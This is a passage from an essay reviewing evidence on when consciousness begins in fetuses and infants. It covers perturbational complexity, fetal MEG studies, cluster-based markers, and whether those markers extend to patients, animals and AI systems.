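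Every fetus has immature hearing. *Neuroprocessing Mechanisms of Music during Fetal and Neonatal Development* reports that MEG can detect fetal responses to sound from 27 weeks, and that these responses get steadily faster until term. A low sPCI at 28 weeks might therefore mean that the fetus is unconscious, its auditory system is slow, or too little of the sound got through the mother's abdomen. Better hearing could also explain a rise in the score over the following weeks.

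There is some evidence that the method can work in adults despite this. *Assessing the state of consciousness for individual patients using complex, statistical stimuli* (2020) measured the complexity of the response to sounds whose statistical properties changed partway through. This auditory version of PCI helped separate minimally conscious patients from unresponsive ones, and after the change in the sound, it was a substantially better predictor than the size of the ordinary brain response. But those patients' hearing had finished developing, even if injury had since damaged it.

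The sensory version of PCI (sPCI) also depends on the stimulus. Montemagno, Courtin and colleagues (2025), in *Sensory-evoked perturbational complexity in human EEG*, calculated a form of PCI from responses to heat and cold on the skin. It was lowest at 42 °C and higher at 10 °C and 60 °C. Menthol or capsaicin cream, which make the skin's temperature sensors more sensitive, lowered the score for cold stimuli. The score also changed with how likely a hot or cold stimulus was. There is no reason to think that people are less conscious when something warm touches them than when something hot or cold does. In Casali's study, by contrast, neither the strength of the magnetic pulse nor its target in the cortex significantly affected PCI in people who were awake. The two studies used different formulas, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that sPCI measures the sensory pathway as well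 as the state of the brain.

Researchers could reduce the problem by testing several senses. If sounds, lights and smells all produced a jump in complexity at the same age, immature hearing would be a poor explanation. *The functional foetal brain*, a 2026 meta-analysis, confirms that fetal MEG can measure responses to light as well as to sound in the last trimester. Researchers could also compare the same infant awake and asleep on the same day, when its hearing would be equally mature. A beep may have less effect on a sleeping brain, though, even one that is dreaming. If so, sPCI would miss dreams, and the ability to detect dreaming is what made PCI more useful than the local-global task.

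### Complexity falls as birth approaches

A study that Frohlich, Moser and four colleagues published in *Nature Mental Health* in 2024 is the closest anyone has come to testing the idea before birth. They used MEG to record how fetuses and newborns responded to sequences of tones, and measured the complexity of the responses. Helmholtz Munich's *New insights into human brain development* describes the hypothesis that a more developed brain would give a more complex response. Medical Xpress' *Complexity of brain activity found to decrease with fetal maturation* (2024) reports that complexity instead fell during pregnancy to its lowest prenatal level just before birth, and continued to fall afterwards. It fell faster in males.

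"Initially, I was quite surprised," Frohlich told Helmholtz Munich. The authors offer two explanations. One is that as connections develop, the brain's responses become more structured, leaving it fewer ways to respond to the same sound. The other is that the developing brain loses surplus cells and connections, which would also reduce the number of possible activity patterns.

The measure was probably picking up something other than consciousness, such as the disorder of an immature brain. Lempel-Ziv compression cannot distinguish rich activity from random activity, because both are hard to compress. If complexity tracked consciousness here as it does in adults, fetuses would become less conscious as birth approached, and boys would lose consciousness faster than girls, which hardly anyone would accept.

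This complicates the case for sPCI, because if a healthy maturing brain produces a simple, orderly response, a low score could be a sign of development rather than of unconsciousness. But the study does not refute the proposal, because it used one-dimensional signals, each a single series of values over time. PCI requires a table with a row for each part of the cortex. A mature brain could respond in an orderly way in every region and still score high if the regions responded differently from one another, and a single signal cannot show whether they do.

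### Spontaneous activity and conflicting measures

Frohlich and Bayne cite several EEG studies in which the complexity of brain activity recorded without a stimulus instead rises during the weeks around birth. Some of these studies measured how brain regions combine their activity. Frohlich and Bayne consider the rise consistent with consciousness emerging gradually soon after birth, but say the falling complexity of the response to tones complicates that interpretation.

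Spontaneous complexity during infant sleep follows the adult pattern fairly well. It is generally lower in quiet sleep, the infant counterpart of deep sleep, than in active sleep. Since infants may not dream in active sleep, this difference shows that complexity tracks their sleep state, but not necessarily that it tracks experience.

Complexity may rise with age simply because the EEG signal becomes more continuous. A very premature infant's EEG alternates between bursts of activity and near silence, and the silences get shorter as the infant matures. Semeia, Zaylaa and colleagues (2025), with Frohlich as senior author, reported results that suggest this explanation in *Neural complexity in preterm infants is predicted by developmental variables*. They recorded 28 preterm infants of 27 to 34 weeks with eight electrodes and applied four complexity algorithms. They also largely reproduced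 the sex differences found in fetuses in the 2024 study, which is reassuring because the infants and the kind of recording were different.

The explanation is still tentative. Semeia and colleagues tested directly whether the change in bursting accounts for the effect of age on complexity. For the whole recordings, the result was just short of significance with all four algorithms (p = 0.08 after correction). The newest algorithm also gave unexpectedly different results from the older ones.

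This kind of disagreement is a general problem. Moser, Bensaid and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Complexity of Fetal MEG Signals*, compared measures of compressibility, entropy and fractal structure on 45 fetal and 15 newborn recordings. For each recording they chose one sensor that picked up brain activity and a control sensor at least 15 centimetres away. In newborns, most of the measures distinguished the two sensors. Lempel-Ziv complexity was higher at the control sensor, as expected, because that sensor recorded only background noise and the measure is highest for pure noise. In fetuses, Lempel-Ziv and most of the other measures did not distinguish the two sensors, possibly because the control sensor also picked up signals from the mother's body.

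In the 2019 comparison, none of the measures changed with gestational age in the fetuses, although the 2024 study found a clear decline. The earlier analysis used minute-long stretches of recording, while the later one looked at the response to the tones. But even on the same newborn data, two supposedly equivalent measures in the 2019 comparison gave opposite results. Moser and colleagues also note that some entropy measures reverse direction during sleep depending on the timescale, and that filtering a signal more narrowly lowers its Lempel-Ziv complexity. They still recommend Lempel-Ziv, mostly for convenience, because it has one setting and took 0.29 seconds per subject, while the slowest alternative had seven settings and took 38 minutes.

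A claim that complexity rises or falls around birth means little unless it specifies the stimulus, the filter and the algorithm. Anyone who develops sPCI will need to choose all three before looking at the results, because otherwise they could easily find a version that gives the answer they expect.

### Has anyone measured sPCI in an infant?

In 2024 Frohlich and Bayne wrote that sPCI had "yet to be properly implemented" with recordings from many sensors in newborns or fetuses, though work was under way. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a measurement. Semeia's study used spontaneous activity, as did *Complexity analysis of functional network development in endogenous high-density EEG*, which Mashmoushi, David and Wallois presented at a conference in March 2026.

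A beep-and-zip study of preterm infants looks feasible with existing equipment and methods. The original PCI needs at least 60 EEG channels, and *Diffusion-based translation between unpaired spontaneous premature neonatal EEG and fetal MEG* (Brebion, Gallard and colleagues, 2025) used 64- or 128-channel recordings from premature infants. The newer version of PCI, which counts how often the signal switches between states, needs fewer channels and detected 91.9% of minimally conscious adults.

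MEG has been harder to use on infants. Conventional sensors need liquid helium, so they sit in a rigid, insulated device. Corvilain and colleagues (2025) explain that arrays built for pregnant women cover only part of a newborn's head at a time, while the sensors in an adult helmet are too far from an infant's brain, which weakens the signal and makes its source harder to locate. Optically pumped magnetometers, a newer type of sensor, don't need helium and are small enough to wear close to the head. They could give sPCI the whole-cortex coverage that the 2024 study lacked.

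Researchers have also begun using the new sensors on fetuses, and Brebion and colleagues expect this to increase interest in fetal recording. But fetal data are still scarce and noisy, so preterm infants are the more promising subjects for now, though they may be in a different state from fetuses of the same age because they no longer receive the placenta's sedatives.

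## Combining many markers, in infants and in other subjects that cannot report

In *Consciousness in the cradle*, Frohlich and his co-authors proposed a cluster-based approach, in which researchers take many markers validated in adults and look for an age at which several appear together. They do not expect tones or complexity to settle the question alone. Frohlich and Bayne argue that nobody can confidently apply any single adult marker to infants, but that if many appear at a similar age, it is reasonable to infer that consciousness is present by then.

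Frohlich and Bayne also think that a mixed set of markers avoids favouring one theory of consciousness. The local-global task draws on global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, while PCI draws on integrated information theory.

The philosopher Henry Taylor had suggested something similar in *What is it like to be a baby?* (2022). He borrowed a method from philosophical work on natural kinds, the groupings that exist in nature whether or not anyone has named them. In the same way, doctors often group symptoms that regularly occur together before they know why, because the pattern suggests a common cause.

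### How to weigh a marker

Frohlich and Bayne judge a marker that an infant shows by its specificity, the share of unconscious subjects who lack it, and a marker that an infant doesn't show by its sensitivity, the share of conscious subjects who have it. Speech has high specificity but low sensitivity, since many conscious people cannot speak, so the fact that babies don't talk is very weak evidence that they aren't conscious.

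Suppose that 30% of conscious subjects and 5% of unconscious subjects show some marker. Finding it multiplies the odds that a subject is conscious by 6 (0.30/0.05). Failing to find it multiplies them by about 0.74 (0.70/0.95), which is only a small change. A marker with 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity would be more useful when absent. Finding it would nearly double the odds, but failing to find it would cut them to a tenth.

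Nobody knows the real percentages for infants. Frohlich and Bayne rely on findings from adults and say that future work should provide guidance on weighting the markers. They focus on brain activity because young infants lack the motor control for intentional action, the most reliable behavioural sign, and because looking and crying are uncertain signs.

### Networks, attention and speech

The default mode network is a set of brain regions that become active when people rest, daydream or think about themselves. In adults, it tends to become less active when the networks for dealing with the outside world become more active, and vice versa. This alternation disappears under deep anaesthesia and after severe brain injury, and returns as people regain consciousness.

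Hu, Cusack and Naci (2022), in *Typical and disrupted brain circuitry for conscious awareness*, looked for the same arrangement in fMRI scans of 282 full-term newborns. They measured how closely activity was correlated across 19 brain regions. Correlations were stronger between regions in the same network than between regions in different networks. The default mode network was least correlated with the dorsal attention network, which directs attention to the outside world. Premature infants also showed this pattern once they reached full-term age. In scans taken at an average of 34.6 weeks, only the dorsal attention network was distinct, and the relationship between the two networks was missing.

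This is weaker than saying that newborns have the adult arrangement. Hu and colleagues counted the relationship as present if the two networks were less correlated than the other pairs, which does not require one to become less active when the other becomes more active. They also took their regions from a map of adult networks. When they let an algorithm group the regions freely, the adult regions separated cleanly into three networks, but the newborn regions came out mixed. An earlier study by Eyre and colleagues used the same collection of scans and found no default mode network. Hu and colleagues think a setting in that study's method could explain this.

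Passos-Ferreira adds that the default mode network can be connected in unconscious people and disconnected in conscious ones. So the newborn result gives modest support for consciousness at birth, and the missing pattern at 34 weeks is only weak evidence against consciousness before birth.

Attention is harder to interpret because some forms of it work without consciousness. People with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex, can respond to objects they say they cannot see. Newborns turn towards striking things, but this may also be automatic. By three months, striking things activate frontal and parietal brain regions, as they do in adults. At around four months, infants can resist looking at a cue once they have learned that something attractive will appear elsewhere.

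Frohlich and Bayne find the attentional blink more convincing. Viewers watch a stream of pictures containing two targets, and if the second comes too soon after the first, they miss it. In adults, this happens only if they consciously saw the first target. Hochmann and Kouider tracked where infants looked when faces appeared and found a blink in five-month-olds. It lasted about 1,200 milliseconds, compared with 200 in adults and three-year-olds. Passos-Ferreira considers this suggestive, but notes that some researchers doubt whether infants under six months have a genuine attentional blink, and that a blink might occur in unconscious perception.

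The McGurk effect involves combining sight and sound. If adults hear "ba" while watching lips say "ga", they typically hear "da". The effect disappears if experimenters keep the lips out of the viewer's awareness by flashing other images, so it seems to require consciously seeing them. Researchers infer it in infants partly from how long they look at a display. Frohlich and Bayne report that it is consistent from five months and less consistent from four. (The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives four months, citing the same main study.)

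### Why pain is missing from the list

Many people care about infant consciousness because of pain, but Frohlich and Bayne leave pain out. They see no well-confirmed way to distinguish pain in a fetus or young infant from unfelt nociception. A newborn's brain may respond to a needle much as an adult's does, but the similarity could come from the part of the response that happens with or without pain. They think researchers need a general account of when consciousness begins before they can determine when pain begins.

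This makes sense as a research strategy, but it doesn't much help a doctor deciding today whether to give a newborn pain relief. Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* is more useful here because it recommends proportionate precautions wherever sentience is a realistic possibility, even before the science is settled.

### Frohlich's estimates

Frohlich has given several answers, with different degrees of confidence. In their 2024 review, he and Bayne conclude that consciousness is likely to be in place by five months, "if not earlier". They say the network evidence makes brief periods of consciousness plausible from birth or soon after, but nobody has yet observed the behavioural markers at birth. To fill this gap, they suggest tracking newborns' eyes and pupils, and using ultrasound to record how fetuses react to face-like patterns of red light shone into the womb.

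*New research sheds fresh light on the mystery of infant consciousness* makes a bolder claim, reporting evidence that infants are already conscious in some form by birth. In the 2024 Psyche essay, Frohlich personally predicts that consciousness starts "sometime near birth – if not a bit earlier". He expects it to emerge gradually but thinks there must still be a first moment, as when someone slowly turns up a dimmer switch.

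Frohlich also gives an argument that does not depend on markers. He writes that if consciousness has a practical use, there is a fairly strong case that it begins at birth, when an infant leaves the safety of the womb and its body has to become more autonomous. But newborns still depend on other people for nearly everything, and breathing and feeding could run on reflexes for a while. The argument explains why consciousness might be useful soon after birth, but it gives little reason to think consciousness has begun by then.

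### Is there really a cluster?

| Marker | Earliest age reported |
|---|---|
| Response to global deviants | 35 weeks of gestation (disputed) |
| Default mode network | 37 weeks of gestation, in fetuses |
| Relationship between default mode and attention networks | Full term |
| Frontal and parietal response to striking stimuli | 3 months |
| Attention controlled from within | 4 months |
| McGurk effect | 4–5 months |
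| Attentional blink | 5 months |

These ages span about six months, a long time for an infant. All the markers have appeared by five months, so that age works better as a cautious upper limit than as an estimate of when consciousness begins. Some of the ages may also depend more on which infants were tested than on when the markers first appear. Basirat's team found a global response at three months because they tested three-month-olds.

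Taylor and Bremner (2024), in *Cluster Kinds and the Developmental Origins of Consciousness*, like the method but point out that the date depends on which markers are chosen. Medical Xpress' *Researchers propose a new way to identify when consciousness emerges* (2024) lists their examples. At around one year, infants point things out to other people, pull a support to get an object resting on it, and copy actions they saw earlier. Other markers appear only at three or four years. Taylor and Bremner suggest that there may be an early and a late cluster, or a gradual accumulation with no clear cluster.

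Frohlich and Bayne's rule for absent markers addresses part of this. A baby who cannot yet point may be conscious but lack the motor and social skills to point, so the late markers have low sensitivity. But the same could be said of almost anything a young infant fails to do. Unless researchers can name some markers whose absence would count heavily against consciousness, the approach will tend to favour early dates whatever they find.

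Passos-Ferreira discusses a candidate that Frohlich and Bayne do not mention. If an object appears briefly with four dots around it, and the dots remain after it disappears, adults often fail to see the object. This masking effect does not occur in infants under seven months. According to recurrent processing theory, vision becomes conscious only when higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones, and masking seems to work by disrupting those signals. If masking does not disrupt an infant's vision, the signals may be absent, and the infant may have no visual experience.

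Passos-Ferreira suggests that infants could have the early feedback that vision needs without the later feedback that masking disrupts, but acknowledges that this is somewhat speculative. The theory could also be wrong. Either way, the result is only about vision, so an infant without visual experience could still hear or feel.

Even if several markers appear at nearly the same age, consciousness might not be the cause. Frohlich and Bayne describe how infant brain networks mature as neurons develop, form more synapses and gain the insulation that speeds up their signals. A faster, better-connected brain would probably get better at combining sights with sounds, directing attention and learning sequences at around the same time, whether or not it was conscious. Three independent markers that each multiplied the odds of consciousness by 6 would together multiply them by 216, but if all three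 came from the same improvement in wiring, they might provide little more evidence than one.

Using only markers validated in adults does not solve this problem. The McGurk effect may require awareness in adults who have spent decades listening to speech, but an infant's brain might combine the same signals automatically. Researchers could test the same infant before, during and after anaesthesia for a necessary operation. If several neural markers disappeared and returned together, maturation could not explain this, because the infant would be practically the same age throughout. But the anaesthesia could still suppress the markers directly, rather than by removing consciousness, so this test would not be conclusive either.

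Passos-Ferreira thinks the question remains open but the case for newborn consciousness is strong, partly because theorists have started to agree. Those who tie consciousness to sensory processing tended to accept that newborns are conscious, while those who tie it to higher cognition tended to deny it. Some of the second group have changed their minds because of evidence that cognitive networks work earlier than expected. Passos-Ferreira thinks stronger markers may require better theories, whereas Frohlich and Bayne want to proceed without choosing a theory. Most researchers seem closer to Frohlich and Bayne. When Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers asked for the best guide to infant consciousness, allowing more than one answer, 60% chose behavioural markers, 59% neural markers and 30% theories.

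### Unresponsive patients, animals and AI

The same problem arises for any subject that cannot report. In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024), Bayne, Seth and colleagues call for validated tests that apply to many kinds of systems. Validation is difficult because checking a test normally requires already knowing which subjects are conscious. Their "iterative natural kind strategy" is to start with people who can report, find tests that agree with each other, and extend them step by step to less similar subjects, revising them along the way.

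Markers of consciousness are easiest to extend to unresponsive patients because most of them had ordinary adult brains before their injury. Researchers have found that some patients who cannot move still understand language and can change their brain activity when asked to imagine doing something. Patients who recover can sometimes describe what they experienced. Infants cannot follow such instructions or describe their experiences later.

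The gap is wider with animals. In *The hatching of consciousness*, Birch (2021) notes that scientists can use masking to separate conscious from unconscious vision in humans and other primates, but have no comparable method for other animals. Birch still rejects the idea that verbal report is the gold standard and wants better markers. In *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy* (2024), Bayne and colleagues respond to Brown and colleagues' questions about applying the strategy to animals, and say they are unsure how much the two groups disagree.

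The anatomical argument does not transfer well to animals, because it depends on which parts of the human brain seem to support experience. Fish have no layered cortex like ours, yet 74% of the people Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers surveyed said some fish are conscious. A computer has no thalamus or cortex, but their absence would settle whether it can be conscious only if nothing else could do their job, and people disagree about that.

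PCI has a different problem because its cutoff comes from adult human brains. Someone could disturb a computer program, record what changes and compress the record, but they would have to decide what counts as a pulse, which variables to record and for how long. Different choices would give different scores, and no programs are known to be conscious or unconscious as awake and anaesthetised volunteers are. Integrated information theory, which inspired PCI, holds that a system in which signals only travel forward has no integrated information, however complex its output.

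The response to global deviants is the easiest marker to reproduce in software. A few lines of code can count how often a program has received each four-tone sequence and use the counts as probabilities. If the common sequence makes up three quarters of the total and the rare one a quarter, the rare one has a surprise value of −log₂ 0.25, or 2 bits, against about 0.4 bits for the common one. The program detects every global deviant this way, but hardly anyone would think it has experiences. In adults, the response is evidence of consciousness because it comes and goes with their awareness of the sounds, and nobody has established such a link for the program.

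This is also a problem for Frohlich's suggestion in Psyche that a newborn's ability to form expectations might be evidence of consciousness. He relies on predictive coding, the view that experience comes from the brain's inferences about the world. But prediction alone cannot be enough for consciousness, or the counting program would be conscious. Large language models do far more than count, but they are trained to predict text, so they would register a broken pattern whether or not they experienced anything.

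Language models raise a further difficulty, which Birch calls the gaming problem in *The Edge of Sentience*. They learn from human writing, including descriptions of feelings, so they can behave in ways that people treat as evidence of feeling even if they feel nothing. Birch therefore looks for evidence in how a system works internally. Infants have not learned their behaviour from such writing.

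Several years before his work on infants, Frohlich argued in the Nautilus essay *Here's How We'll Know an AI Is Conscious* (2019) that we should seriously consider that an AI might be conscious if it asked unprompted questions about subjective experience, such as why red feels like red. Because an AI could pick up such questions from books, he proposed keeping it away from the internet and from writing about consciousness, then interviewing it. One interview question was "What if my red is your blue?", and an AI that replied by asking whether its red might be your hamburger would have missed the point.

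Today's language models can discuss inverted colours fluently, but their training text includes the philosophy that Frohlich wanted to exclude, so we can learn little from their answers. A fair test would need a model trained on text without any discussion of experience. It is hard to see how anyone could remove all of it, because people describe what they see and feel in almost everything they write.

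The essay compares AI with brain-injured patients and does not mention infants, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that research on infant consciousness overlaps with debates about machines, for which the behavioural and neural evidence is "even more indirect". In Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers's survey, most respondents thought newborns were conscious, but only 6% said some current AI systems are, and 39% said some future ones will be. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* (2026) that experts do not know whether AI is conscious.

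Frohlich and Bayne's rule about sensitivity also applies to Frohlich's interview. Every infant would fail the interview, so failing it would not show that an AI lacks experience.
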